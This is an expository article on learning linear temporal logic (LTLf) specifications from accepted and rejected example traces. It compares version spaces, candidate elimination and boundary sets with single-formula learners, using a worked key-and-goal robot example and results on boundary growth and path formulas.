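# Keeping every temporal formula that fits the examples, or choosing one

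## Temporal formulas, example traces and why many formulas fit

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events follow one another in time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for specifying what computer programs should do, and engineers use it widely to check hardware and software against their requirements. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use it too, because many tasks depend on the order of events as well as on the events themselves. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects waste in an office and empties it into a trash container. A run is good if the robot visits the office and then the container, and bad if it visits them in the reverse order.

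People who know what a robot should do often cannot write it down as a formula. They can usually still watch a run and judge whether it is acceptable, as Roy and Huang (2026) point out in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. A learner can try to infer the rule from these judgements, but a handful of runs almost always fits many rules. The learner can keep all the rules that fit or choose one and discard the rest.

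### Traces and temporal operators

A trace records one run as a finite sequence of steps. Each step is the set of propositions (yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent picks up the key") that are true at that moment. If k stands for picking up the key and g for reaching the goal, then {k};{g} is a trace in which only k is true at step one and only g is true at step two. A step at which neither is true is written {}.

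LTL formulas combine propositions by means of the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) and the temporal operators X (next), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined the variant for runs that do end, LTLf, whose syntax is the same. Write w, i ⊨ φ for "φ is true at step i of the trace w", and let w have n steps. The temporal part of the definition is short:

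- w, i ⊨ X φ if i < n and w, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- w, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a step j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, such that w, j ⊨ ψ, and w, m ⊨ φ for every m with i ≤ m < j.
- F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

A proposition is true at step i if it belongs to the set at step i. A trace satisfies a formula, and the formula accepts the trace, if the formula is true at step one.

| Formula | Condition | True on | False on |
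|---|---|---|---|
| k | k holds at step one | {k};{g} | {g};{k} |
| X g | there is a second step, and g holds there | {k};{g} | {g} |
| F g | g holds at some step | {k};{};{g} | {k};{k} |
| G k | k holds at every step | {k};{k} | {k};{g} |
| ¬g U k | k holds at some step, and g at no step before it | {};{k};{g} | {g};{k} |

Some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, so G X k is false on every finite trace. On an infinite run, G F g means that g recurs forever. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace, G F g and F G g both mean only that g holds at the last step. G(k → F g) remains useful under their finite reading, where it means that whenever k holds, g holds at that step or a later one.

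### Samples, size and entailment

A sample is a set of traces, each labelled positive (accepted) or negative (rejected). A formula is consistent with the sample if it is true on every positive trace and false on every negative trace. If {k};{g} is positive and {g} is negative, then X g is consistent and F g is not, since F g is true on both. This definition assumes that every label is correct. For noisy data, Neider and Roy (2025) describe methods in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that minimise the share of misclassified traces instead.

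One way learners compare formulas is by size, the number of nodes in the formula's syntax tree, with a negated proposition counting as one node. F k has size 2 and ¬g U k has size 3. Papers define size differently. Neider and Roy count each distinct subformula once, so (p U G q) ∨ X G q has size 6, although its tree has 8 nodes.

The other comparison is by entailment. One formula entails another if every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, F(k ∧ F g) entails F k, because picking up the key and later reaching the goal includes picking up the key. Two formulas that entail each other are equivalent, meaning that they accept the same traces and differ only in how they are written. If only one formula entails the other, it is more specific and the other is more general. Deciding whether one LTLf formula entails another is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest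 problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

### The key-and-goal example

An agent moves around a small grid with a key and a goal. Someone shows it the run {k};{g}, in which the agent picks up the key and then reaches the goal, and labels the run accepted. They label a second run, {g}, in which the agent reaches the goal without the key, as rejected. The learner considers six formulas, which make up its hypothesis class.

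| Formula | Condition | Size | On {k};{g} | On {g} | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F k | the agent picks up the key | 2 | true | false | yes |
| F g | the agent reaches the goal | 2 | true | true | no |
| F k ∧ F g | it does both, in either order | 5 | true | false | yes |
| F(k ∧ F g) | it picks up the key and reaches the goal then or later | 5 | true | false | yes |
| ¬g U k | it picks up the key and does not reach the goal before that | 3 | true | false | yes |
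| G(k → F g) | whenever it picks up the key, it reaches the goal then or later | 5 | true | true | no |

All six formulas accept the positive trace {k};{g}, so it eliminates none of them. The negative trace {g} eliminates F g and G(k → F g), which both accept it, and leaves four formulas. F g accepts {g} because g occurs. G(k → F g) accepts it because the agent never picks up the key, so the condition never applies and the formula is true by default.

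The smallest of them is F k. A learner that returns the smallest consistent formula would therefore give the agent the task "pick up the key", and the agent would pick up the key and stop, even though both labels are correct and the formula fits both.

Entailment orders the four surviving formulas differently. F(k ∧ F g) entails F k ∧ F g, which entails F k. ¬g U k also entails F k, but it neither entails nor is entailed by the other two, since it accepts {k}, which they reject, and rejects {g};{k};{g}, which they accept. The smallest formula, F k, is therefore also the most general, and the most specific are F(k ∧ F g) and ¬g U k. The person probably meant F(k ∧ F g), though ¬g U k would be a sensible reading if their only worry was an agent at the goal without its key. Both formulas fit the two example traces, so the choice between them needs more information.

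### Where the surplus of formulas comes from

The ambiguity is worse when the learner can choose from all of LTLf over k and g instead of a class of six formulas. The proposition k fits both traces, because k holds at step one of {k};{g} and not at step one of {g}. The formula ¬g also fits both. These two formulas have size 1 and are not equivalent, so even asking for the smallest formula does not determine a single answer. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, observe that such ties occur, and their learner does not rank the tied formulas.

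Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, show the same thing on a program in which two processes take turns at a shared resource. Given one correct run, an existing learner may return only the proposition that process 0 is at its first instruction. More correct runs may not change the answer, since every run of the program starts there. In another example, a robot has one good run, in which it starts in region A and then stays in B forever, and one bad run, in which it enters a dangerous region R and stays there. A learner may return a formula that requires the robot to start in A and stay in B from the next step on, although the developer only wanted it not to get stuck in R.

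Many formulas fit partly because there are so many of them and each label is only a yes or no. Raha and colleagues report that the number of formulas of size s in the fragment of LTLf without U grows roughly like 7^s. Some consistent formula always exists as long as no trace carries both labels. Neider and Gavran build one by describing the first place where each positive trace differs from each negative trace, then joining these descriptions with ∧ and ∨. For the key-and-goal sample this gives k ∧ ¬g, which fits but only describes step one of the positive trace and has nothing to do with the task.

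More traces rule out more formulas, but in an unrestricted class they may never leave just one. In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) ask when a finite set of labelled traces singles out one formula, up to equivalence, among all formulas built from given operators. For most choices of operators, no such set exists over finite traces. For example, F k has the rivals k ∨ X k, k ∨ X k ∨ X X k and so on, each of which means that the agent picks up the key within some fixed number of steps. Any finite sample has a longest trace, and a rival whose deadline lies beyond the end of that trace agrees with F k on the whole sample. A similar problem arises even for formulas built only from F and ∧.

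Limiting the size of formulas removes that obstacle, because only finitely many formulas then remain. Every formula that isn't equivalent to the intended one can be excluded with one trace each. This is a good reason for learners to fix a bounded hypothesis class in advance, though the intended formula may be larger than the limit.

Formulas that fit the same examples can differ subtly, as in Roy and Huang's motivating example. A user wants a delivery robot to follow every pickup with a delivery, with no second pickup in between. The user accepts {pickup};{deliver} and rejects {pickup, deliver}. The intended rule, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), fits both examples, and so does G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a later delivery but allows further pickups before it. The trace {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}, which the user has not yet seen, satisfies only the second formula.

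Sometimes the environment rules out every trace that would separate two formulas. In Taxi, a standard test environment in which a cab fetches and delivers a passenger, let p mean that the passenger is in the cab and g that the passenger has arrived. Roy and Huang note that F g and F(p ∧ F g) agree on every run that can happen, since the cab cannot deliver a passenger without first picking the passenger up. Labelling more runs therefore cannot separate the two formulas. The difference doesn't matter as long as the agent stays in Taxi, but it would matter in an environment where a passenger could arrive by other means.

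The number of consistent formulas is largest when there are no negative traces. Demonstrations usually have none, because people show how to do a task and seldom how to fail at it, and in fields such as driving or medicine a deliberate failure may be dangerous. The formula "true", which every trace satisfies, is then always consistent, and Neider and Roy point out that it is also the smallest. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) therefore look for a most specific formula within a size limit, which excludes "true" in most cases but does not guarantee a single answer. For example, given only {k};{g}, all six key-and-goal formulas are consistent, and for three of them, F(k ∧ F g), ¬g U k and G(k → F g), the class contains no more specific formula.

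### Keeping the set or returning one formula

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) introduced the term "version space" for the set of all candidate rules that agree with the examples, in work on a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. For temporal formulas, the version space is the set of all formulas in the hypothesis class that are consistent with the sample. In the key-and-goal example, it consists of F k, F k ∧ F g, F(k ∧ F g) and ¬g U k. A new label can remove formulas from the set but cannot add any. If the intended formula is in the class and the labels are right, it stays in the set.

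A single-formula learner returns one consistent formula and discards the rest. Neider and Gavran's algorithm searches for a consistent formula of size 1, then size 2, and so on, and returns the first it finds. The rationale is that people understand short formulas more easily. On the class of six, it returns F k. Unless the user asks for more solutions, the output doesn't show that three other formulas fit equally well.

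An agent that keeps all four formulas can work out that stopping after the key satisfies F k and ¬g U k but violates the other two, whereas {k};{g} satisfies all four. It can therefore go on to the goal without knowing which formula the person had in mind. Keeping four formulas takes almost no memory or computing time, but a class of realistic size takes much more. To identify rules of size 7 over three propositions, Roy and Huang's learner had to generate as many as 5.1 million candidate formulas. Whether such a set is worth keeping depends on how much memory and computing time it takes and how often its members agree on something the agent can use.

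## Candidate elimination and boundary sets

Tom Mitchell, who introduced version spaces in 1977 and returned to them in a 1982 article in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the order from specific to general to avoid storing the whole set of consistent formulas. If a formula accepts a trace, so does every more general formula, and if it rejects a trace, so does every more specific one. A label that eliminates one formula therefore eliminates others, and the learner can keep track of the whole set by storing only its most specific and most general members.

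### From a full list to two boundaries

The simplest way to compute a version space is list-then-eliminate, as Mitchell (1997) calls it in slides for his textbook *Machine Learning*. The learner lists every formula in the hypothesis class, then goes through the labelled traces and removes any formula that gives a wrong verdict. The remaining formulas are the version space. This works for the six key-and-goal formulas, but it needs a finite class and enough memory for the whole list.

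Mitchell's alternative stores only the specific boundary, which holds the most specific members of the version space, and the general boundary, which holds the most general ones. In his teaching example, each candidate rule describes the days on which someone enjoys sport as a conjunction of requirements on six attributes, including sky, air temperature and wind. After four labelled days, six rules remain. The most specific requires a sunny sky, warm air and a strong wind. One of the two most general rules requires only a sunny sky, and the other requires only warm air. The remaining three rules each combine two of the three requirements. A learner that stores the three boundary rules can reconstruct the other three, since each lies between the specific rule and at least one general rule.

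### The representation theorem

The two boundary sets determine the version space for any finite hypothesis class. A formula φ in the class belongs to the version space exactly when some formula α in the specific boundary entails φ and φ entails some formula β in the general boundary.

Suppose that φ lies between two such formulas, α and β, so that α implies φ and φ implies β. Every positive trace satisfies α, because α is consistent, and therefore satisfies φ. Every negative trace violates β, because β is consistent, and therefore violates φ. Hence φ is consistent.

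For the other direction, suppose that φ is in the version space. If φ is not in the specific boundary, some member is more specific than φ, so we can move to that member and repeat. Each formula is strictly more specific than all those before it, so no formula repeats. In a finite class the sequence must therefore stop, and it can only stop at a member of the specific boundary. That member entails φ, so it can serve as α. The same argument with more general formulas gives a suitable β.

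Only this second half of the proof uses the finiteness of the class. In an infinite class the walk may go on forever. One example is the class of alternatives to F k that set a deadline for picking up the key: k, k ∨ X k, k ∨ X k ∨ X X k and so on. They all accept {k};{g} and reject {g}, so they are all in the version space. The specific boundary is {k}, but each formula entails the next, so there is no most general member and the general boundary is empty. A learner that relied on the boundaries would wrongly conclude that no formula fits. If the class also contains F k, which all the others entail, the general boundary becomes {F k} and the theorem holds again.

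Hirsh (1991), in *Theoretical Underpinnings of Version Spaces*, gave conditions under which boundaries represent a set of rules, whatever its source. The set must be closed, meaning it contains every rule of the class that lies between two of its members, and bounded, meaning every member lies between a most specific member and a most general one. The first half of the proof above shows that a version space is always closed, but it may not be bounded, as with the deadline formulas without F k.

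A computer also needs the boundaries to be finite. *The Common Order-Theoretic Structure of Version Spaces and ATMS's* (Gunter, Ngair and colleagues, 1990) compares two infinite classes of regions in a square, where the examples are points inside or outside the target region. The first class is all rectangles with sides parallel to the square's. There are uncountably many, but a single negative point leaves only four most general rectangles: the parts of the square to its left, to its right, above it and below it. The second class is all convex regions, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. A negative point at the centre leaves uncountably many most general regions, because a line through the centre at any angle gives a different one.

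Gunter and colleagues also proved a test for telling such classes apart in advance. Every finite sample has finite boundaries if the class meets two requirements:

- A single labelled example always leaves a version space with finite boundaries.
- Any two rules have finitely many minimal common generalisations, and every other common generalisation lies above one of these. The mirror-image condition holds for common specialisations.

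Rectangles meet both requirements, but convex regions fail the first. The minimal common generalisation of two rectangles is the smallest rectangle that contains both.

Small boundaries can also be useless. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a class that contains every possible rule. Its specific boundary has one member, which accepts only the positive examples, and its general boundary has one member, which accepts everything except the negative examples. In the key-and-goal example, these would be "the run is exactly {k};{g}" and "the run is anything but {g}". For any unlabelled run, half of the rules that fit the examples accept it and half reject it, so the learner can't generalise unless the class is restricted.

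### Updating the boundaries

Candidate elimination is Mitchell's procedure for revising the boundaries one example at a time. It starts with the most specific and the most general members of the whole class. When a positive trace arrives, the learner takes these steps:

1. Remove from the general boundary every formula that rejects the trace. Everything more specific than such a formula rejects the trace too, so it needs no replacement.
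2. Remove from the specific boundary every formula that rejects the trace, and replace it with its minimal generalisations, which are the most specific formulas of the class that it entails and that accept the trace. Keep only those that entail some member of the general boundary.
3. Remove from the specific boundary any formula that is more general than another member.

A negative trace calls for the same steps with the two boundaries exchanged:

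1. Remove from the specific boundary every formula that accepts the trace.
2. Remove from the general boundary every formula that accepts the trace, and replace it with its minimal specialisations, which are the most general formulas of the class that entail it and that reject the trace. Keep only those that some member of the specific boundary entails.
3. Remove from the general boundary any formula that is more specific than another member.

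The condition at the end of step 2 means the learner never needs to recheck earlier traces. Any formula that entails a member of the general boundary rejects every negative trace so far, and any formula entailed by a member of the specific boundary accepts every positive trace so far.

In the key-and-goal class, the specific boundary starts as {F(k ∧ F g), ¬g U k, G(k → F g)} and the general boundary as {F k, F g, G(k → F g)}. G(k → F g) belongs to both because it neither entails nor follows from any other formula in the class. The positive trace {k};{g} leaves both boundaries unchanged because it satisfies all six formulas.

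The negative trace {g} changes both boundaries. The specific boundary loses G(k → F g), which accepts the trace, and becomes {F(k ∧ F g), ¬g U k}. In the general boundary, F k rejects the trace and stays. F g accepts it, so the learner replaces F g with F k ∧ F g, the most general formula that entails F g and rejects {g}, but then removes this formula because it is more specific than F k. The learner also removes G(k → F g), which has no specialisation in the class to replace it. The general boundary is now {F k}.

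Suppose the person meant F(k ∧ F g) and labels three more runs. They accept a run in which the agent touches the goal, goes back for the key and returns to the goal. They reject a run that ends with the key in hand, and another in which the agent picks up the key only after its one visit to the goal. The boundaries then converge to one formula.

| Label | Specific boundary | General boundary | Formulas left |
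|---|---|---|---|
| none | F(k ∧ F g); ¬g U k; G(k → F g) | F k; F g; G(k → F g) | 6 |
| {k};{g} accepted | F(k ∧ F g); ¬g U k; G(k → F g) | F k; F g; G(k → F g) | 6 |
| {g} rejected | F(k ∧ F g); ¬g U k | F k | 4 |
| {g};{k};{g} accepted | F(k ∧ F g) | F k | 3 |
| {k} rejected | F(k ∧ F g) | F k ∧ F g | 2 |
| {g};{k} rejected | F(k ∧ F g) | F(k ∧ F g) | 1 |

The third run shows how the learner updates on a positive trace. The run violates ¬g U k, whose only generalisation in the class is F k. The run satisfies F k, so the learner adds F k to the specific boundary, then removes it because F(k ∧ F g) is more specific.

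In a class of six formulas, the boundaries save almost no storage, since at the start they contain every formula except F k ∧ F g. They save more when the order has many formulas between its two ends. To update them, however, the learner must compare formulas by entailment and find minimal generalisations and specialisations. Both tasks are easy for conjunctions of attributes and much harder for richer temporal classes.

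### Boundaries that outgrow the examples

Haussler (1988), in *Quantifying Inductive Bias*, showed that the number of boundary members can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even for a class as simple as conjunctions over Boolean attributes.

Let there be n attributes x1, …, xn, with n even, and let the class be all conjunctions of attributes and negated attributes. Every attribute is true in the one positive example, so no consistent conjunction contains a negated attribute, and the most specific consistent conjunction is x1 ∧ x2 ∧ … ∧ xn. There are also n/2 negative examples. In the first, only x1 and x2 are false; in the second, only x3 and x4 are false; and so on.

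A conjunction of unnegated attributes rejects the first negative example exactly when it contains x1 or x2, because those are the only attributes that are false there. So the consistent conjunctions are those that contain at least one attribute from every pair. The most general ones contain exactly one from each pair, since dropping any attribute would admit a negative example. With two choices for each of n/2 pairs, the general boundary has 2^(n/2) members.

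With n = 4, the general boundary is {x1 ∧ x3, x1 ∧ x4, x2 ∧ x3, x2 ∧ x4}, and the version space has 3² = 9 members, since each pair can contribute its first attribute, its second or both. With n = 40, the sample has 21 examples and the general boundary has 2^20 = 1,048,576 members. The version space has 3^20 members, or about 3.5 billion, so the boundaries are much smaller than a full list of the version space but far larger than the sample.

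The construction also works for temporal formulas. Suppose a robot can visit 40 rooms and the class consists of conjunctions of formulas such as F p1 and F p2, each requiring a visit to one room. A person accepts one run that visits all 40 rooms and rejects 20 runs, each missing a different pair of rooms. The general boundary has the same 1,048,576 members.

The specific boundary in this example has only one member. *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) uses this difference by keeping the specific boundary and replacing the general boundary with a list of the negative examples. A rule is in the version space if some member of the specific boundary entails it and it rejects every listed example. For conjunctions over attributes whose values form a hierarchy, the worst-case time is polynomial in the amount of data. In the example with 40 attributes, the learner stores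 one conjunction and 20 negative examples.

Some negative examples may be redundant. *Using Constraints to Building Version Spaces* (Sebag, 1994) treats each negative example as a constraint on the rules and shows that only the minimal negative examples matter for the general boundary. If a new negative example made only x1 false, every consistent conjunction would have to contain x1. The example that makes both x1 and x2 false would then add nothing, because any conjunction that contains x1 already rejects it.

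### Keeping the examples instead

Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997) went further in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* and dropped both boundaries. The sample and the hypothesis class determine the version space, so a learner can store just the labelled examples and work out what it needs when a question comes up. Most questions about the version space reduce to the consistency problem, the problem of deciding whether the class contains any rule that fits a given sample.

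| Question about the version space | How the learner answers it from the sample |
|---|---|
| Is it empty? | Test whether any consistent formula exists |
| Does it contain φ? | Check that φ is in the class and gives the right verdict on every trace |
| Does every member accept the trace w? | Add w as a negative trace; the answer is yes if no consistent formula remains |
| Does every member reject w? | Add w as a positive trace; the answer is yes if no consistent formula remains |
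| Which members also fit a second sample? | Pool the two samples |

Given the key-and-goal sample, the learner can classify a new run without listing the members of the version space or their boundaries. Suppose the new run is {k};{};{g}, in which the agent pauses between the key and the goal. If the learner adds this run as a negative trace, no formula in the class fits, so every member of the version space (here, all four surviving formulas) must accept it. For the run {k}, F k fits if the run is positive and F(k ∧ F g) fits if it is negative. The members disagree, so a learner that decides by unanimity would abstain.

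The consistency problem is easy for conjunctions. *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) describes a method that builds the most specific conjunction covering all the positive examples and then checks it against the negative ones. For Boolean attributes, this conjunction contains every attribute that is true in all the positive examples and the negation of every attribute that is false in all of them. If it accepts a negative example, no conjunction can fit, because every other conjunction that covers the positive examples is more general and so accepts that example too.

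This makes the example with 40 attributes easy. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are false in a new case and all the other attributes are true. If the learner adds the case as a positive example, the most specific conjunction becomes x4 ∧ … ∧ x40, which accepts the negative example in which only x1 and x2 are false. No conjunction fits all the examples, so all 3.5 billion members of the version space reject the new case. The learner reaches this answer after reading the values of 40 attributes in 22 examples.

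A similar test shows whether only one conjunction is left. The learner drops each attribute separately from the most specific conjunction and checks the result against the negative examples. If every result matches a negative example, no other conjunction is consistent. This works because any other consistent conjunction lacks some attribute of the most specific one, and dropping just that attribute gives a conjunction between the two in generality, which must also be consistent. With 40 attributes, the test takes at most 40 checks.

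Hirsh and colleagues point out that this extends version spaces to classes whose boundaries are exponentially large, infinite or not even well defined. The deadline formulas without F k have boundaries that are not well defined, but for any sample the learner only has to find the longest wait for the key in a positive run and check that the key does not appear within that time in any negative run. Hirsh and colleagues expanded the results in *Version spaces and the consistency problem* (2004).

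Their method depends on the consistency problem being tractable. Haussler showed in 1986 that finding some consistent conjunction is easy, but finding one with the fewest terms is NP-hard. His proof relates the problem to minimum set cover, the problem of finding the fewest given sets that together cover everything. A greedy method that repeatedly adds the term ruling out the most remaining negative examples gets within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

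A learner of temporal formulas usually limits their size, and the consistency problem is then to decide whether any formula within the limit fits the examples. For the robot with 40 rooms, this is the harder of Haussler's two problems. Without a size limit, the test for all of LTLf is trivial, because some formula fits whenever no trace carries both labels, but the class is then so rich that the formulas that fit disagree about every run outside the sample. Storing the examples avoids the growth of boundaries that become larger than the examples, but it can take more memory when the boundaries are small. In the key-and-goal table above, a single formula replaces five labelled runs. Storing the examples saves time only where a consistent formula is easy to find.

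### What one wrong label does

All of these representations assume that the labels are correct. Suppose again that the person means F(k ∧ F g), and that the learner has four formulas left after the two original labels. The person then mistakenly rejects {g};{k};{g}, in which the agent touches the goal before going back for the key.

F k, F k ∧ F g and F(k ∧ F g) all accept this run, so candidate elimination removes them. Only ¬g U k is left, and it forms both boundaries, which would normally mean that learning has succeeded. Later labels can only remove formulas, so none can bring back F(k ∧ F g).

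The mistake shows up only if a later label contradicts ¬g U k. If the person now correctly rejects {k}, the run in which the agent takes the key and stops, then ¬g U k is eliminated too, because it accepts that run. This leaves the version space empty. An empty version space can mean that a label is wrong or that the class never contained the intended formula, and the boundaries don't show which.

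Gunter and colleagues describe a partial remedy for wrong labels from Meta-DENDRAL, an early program that learned rules of chemistry. It kept the rules that fitted at least a chosen number of the positive examples and at least a chosen number of the negative ones. This set is also closed, and boundaries can represent it, but someone has to choose the numbers. Methods that weight formulas by probability tolerate wrong labels more gradually.

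A learner that has kept the examples can look for the error by omitting one label at a time and checking whether any formula fits the rest. Omitting either of the two original labels leaves no formula that fits. Omitting the label on {g};{k};{g} leaves F k ∧ F g and F(k ∧ F g), and omitting the label on {k} leaves ¬g U k. The person then has two runs to recheck instead of four.

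## Boundary sets for temporal formulas

Specific and general boundaries help with temporal formulas only if the learner restricts the class of formulas. In full LTLf, the consistent formulas disagree about every trace outside the sample, so the boundaries add no information to the labels. In some smaller classes, one rejected trace leaves infinitely many most general formulas. *Extremal Separation Problems for Temporal Instance Queries* (Jung, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2024) studies a class in which a single accepted trace makes both boundaries finite, and determines how hard it is to find, check and count the boundary members.

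### Why full LTLf settles nothing about new traces

For every trace w there is an LTLf formula χ(w) that is true on w and on no other trace. It lists which propositions hold and which do not at each step, and then requires the trace to end. For the trace {k};{g}, the formula is k ∧ ¬g ∧ X(¬k ∧ g ∧ ¬X true), where ¬X true holds only at the last step.

Suppose that φ fits the sample and that w is a trace nobody has labelled. Two more formulas then fit as well:

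- φ ∨ χ(w) accepts w and agrees with φ on every other trace.
- φ ∧ ¬χ(w) rejects w and agrees with φ on every other trace.

Since w is not in the sample, neither change affects the fit. The version space always contains a formula that accepts w and one that rejects it, so a learner that follows the unanimity rule abstains on every new trace, however many labels it has collected.

The textbook argument that half of all rules accept a new trace assumes a class containing every possible rule. LTLf doesn't contain every rule. For example, no LTLf formula accepts exactly the traces with an even number of steps. The argument above still works because it needs only a formula for each trace that accepts that trace and no other.

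In the key-and-goal example, all four surviving formulas accept {k};{};{g}, the run with a pause between the key and the goal. In full LTLf the learner must also consider F(k ∧ F g) ∧ ¬χ({k};{};{g}), which requires the key and then the goal but forbids this one run. This formula fits both labels, though nobody would want it as a rule. It has 24 nodes, so a modest size limit would exclude it.

As in the class of every possible rule, each boundary has a single member. The specific boundary contains the disjunction of χ(w) over the positive traces, and the general boundary contains the conjunction of ¬χ(w) over the negative ones. Storing these two formulas amounts to storing the labelled traces.

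Removing negation does not solve this problem if disjunction remains. If a formula built from propositions, ∧, ∨, X and F is true on a trace, it stays true when more propositions hold or more steps follow, so no such formula picks out a single trace. But the learner can still describe each positive trace by what holds at each step and join the descriptions with ∨. The result entails every formula in the class that fits the examples. So if any formula fits, this list of the positive examples also fits and is the most specific formula. Jung and colleagues leave out disjunction for this reason, remarking that it would often make the problem trivial.

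### Infinite boundaries and infinite chains

A class without negation or disjunction can still have an infinite boundary. One example is the class of formulas that Jung and colleagues call interval queries. These have the form F(ρ1 ∧ X(ρ2 ∧ … ∧ X ρn)), where each ρ is a set of propositions that must hold together. Such a formula requires a particular pattern over consecutive steps somewhere in the trace.

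Suppose the only proposition is A and a person rejects {};{A}, in which A holds once. This eliminates F A. The most general formulas that remain are F(A ∧ X A), F(A ∧ X X A), F(A ∧ X X X A) and so on, each requiring A to hold twice at a fixed distance. None of them entails another, because A can hold twice at one distance without holding twice at another. Every other consistent formula in the class requires A to hold at least twice at fixed distances, so it entails one of these. The general boundary is therefore infinite after a single label.

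Unlike the empty general boundary of the deadline formulas, this one describes the version space correctly, but no computer can store it.

An accepted trace solves the problem for interval formulas. In the trace {};{A};{};{A};{A}, A holds at steps two, four and five, so any two occurrences are one, two or three steps apart. If the person accepts this trace, the general boundary shrinks to F(A ∧ X A), F(A ∧ X X A) and F(A ∧ X X X A).

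An accepted trace does not always limit the version space in this way. Ten Cate and colleagues describe a chain of formulas built from F and ∧ alone, which they credit to *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (Fortin, Konev and colleagues, 2022). With propositions k and g, the chain is F(k ∧ F g), F(k ∧ F(g ∧ F k)), F(k ∧ F(g ∧ F(k ∧ F g))) and so on. Each formula entails the one before it. F(k ∧ g) entails them all, because F counts the present step, so a single step with both k and g satisfies every F in them. If the person accepts the one-step trace {k,g}, all of these formulas fit it. A learner that moved down the chain one formula at a time would never reach F(k ∧ g).

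### Path formulas

Jung and colleagues avoid this chain by reading "eventually" strictly, so that it refers only to steps after the present one. In the notation used so far, their operator is XF, where X moves forward one step and F allows that step or any later one. On the trace {k}, F k is true but XF k is false. Each nested XF moves forward at least one step, so a formula that is true on a trace of n steps can have at most n − 1 nested XFs.

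A path formula has the form

ρ0 ∧ o1(ρ1 ∧ o2(ρ2 ∧ … ∧ on ρn)),

where each ρ is a set of propositions, possibly empty, and each o is either X or XF. It amounts to an itinerary. The propositions in ρ0 must hold at step one, those in ρ1 at the next step or at some later step, depending on o1, and so on. For example, XF(k ∧ XF g) requires the agent to pick up the key after step one and to reach the goal after that.

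The work comes from database research, where the formula is a query over timestamped facts and a consistent formula is called a "separator". It is also closely related to string matching. Suppose exactly one proposition is true at each step after an empty first step, and each set in the formula after ρ0 contains one proposition. Then a path formula with only XF is true if and only if one string is a subsequence of another, and an interval formula is true if and only if the first string occurs in the second as an unbroken block.

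Path formulas can express only part of the key-and-goal class. If every run begins with an empty step, XF k means that the agent picks up the key at some point, as F k did before. F k and F g can then be written as path formulas, and F k ∧ F g as a conjunction of two. F(k ∧ F g) allows the key and the goal to occur in the same step, so expressing it takes a disjunction of two path formulas, XF(k ∧ g) and XF(k ∧ XF g). Neither ¬g U k nor G(k → F g) has a counterpart among path formulas.

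### Entailment as a map between steps

Candidate elimination depends on comparing formulas. For LTLf in general the comparison is PSPACE-complete, but for path formulas it takes polynomial time. Jung and colleagues show that a path formula q entails a path formula q′ exactly when there is a map from the positions of q′ to the positions of q that meets these conditions:

- It sends the first position to the first position and keeps the order, with no two positions going to the same place.
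- Every proposition that q′ requires at a position is also one that q requires at the corresponding position.
- If q′ has X between two positions, their images are neighbours in q and have X between them.

For example, XF(A ∧ X(B ∧ X C)) entails XF(A ∧ XF C). The map sends A to A and C to C and skips B, which is allowed because the XF between A and C in the second formula lets C hold at any time after A. There is no map in the other direction, because the first formula has three requirements that need separate places and the second formula has only two places.

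If the map exists, any trace that satisfies q also satisfies q′, since each requirement of q′ is met where the map puts it. If no map exists, some trace satisfies q and violates q′. Deleting from this trace every proposition that q does not require cannot make q′ true, so the trace still separates the two formulas. It then consists of the propositions q requires, in order, with idle steps inserted where q has XF.

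### Why the version space is finite

Jung and colleagues assume that the sample contains at least one positive trace. Then a consistent path formula cannot be longer than the shortest positive trace, and it can mention only propositions that occur in every positive trace. Only finitely many formulas satisfy both limits, counting equivalent ones once, so the version space is finite without a separate limit on size, and the representation theorem applies.

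One of their examples has the positive trace {A,B};{A,B} and the negative trace {A}. If path formulas can use XF but not X, each candidate has a set of propositions for step one and another for some later step. There are four possible sets for each, which gives 16 formulas. The negative trace eliminates "true" and A, leaving 14.

The specific boundary has one member, A ∧ B ∧ XF(A ∧ B), which requires everything that the positive trace allows. The general boundary has three members, B, XF A and XF B. B rejects the negative trace because B does not hold there. XF A and XF B reject it because it has no second step. If the class also contains X, the version space grows to 26 formulas and the most specific one becomes A ∧ B ∧ X(A ∧ B), but the general boundary stays the same.

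The strict reading of F matters here. With ordinary F, the learner would have to discard F A because it would accept the trace {A}. Any formula that mentions B would fit, including every formula in an infinite chain like the one for k and g. The boundaries would be A ∧ B and F B, with infinitely many formulas between them.

### Frontiers

The learner needs the nearest neighbours of a formula q to move through the version space. A strengthening frontier of q is a set of formulas more specific than q such that every formula more specific than q entails at least one of them. A weakening frontier of q is a set of formulas more general than q such that every formula more general than q follows from at least one of them.

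Jung and colleagues obtain both frontiers for path formulas by making one small change at a time.

| Direction | Change | Result for XF(A ∧ X B) |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen | add a proposition to one of the sets | XF(A ∧ B ∧ X B) |
| Strengthen | insert an empty position, turning XF into XF XF | XF XF(A ∧ X B) |
| Strengthen | turn XF into X | X(A ∧ X B) |
| Strengthen | append XF and one proposition at the end | XF(A ∧ X(B ∧ XF A)) |
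| Weaken | drop a proposition from one of the sets | XF A |
| Weaken | remove an empty position, turning XF XF into XF | no empty position to remove |
| Weaken | turn X into XF | XF(A ∧ XF B) |

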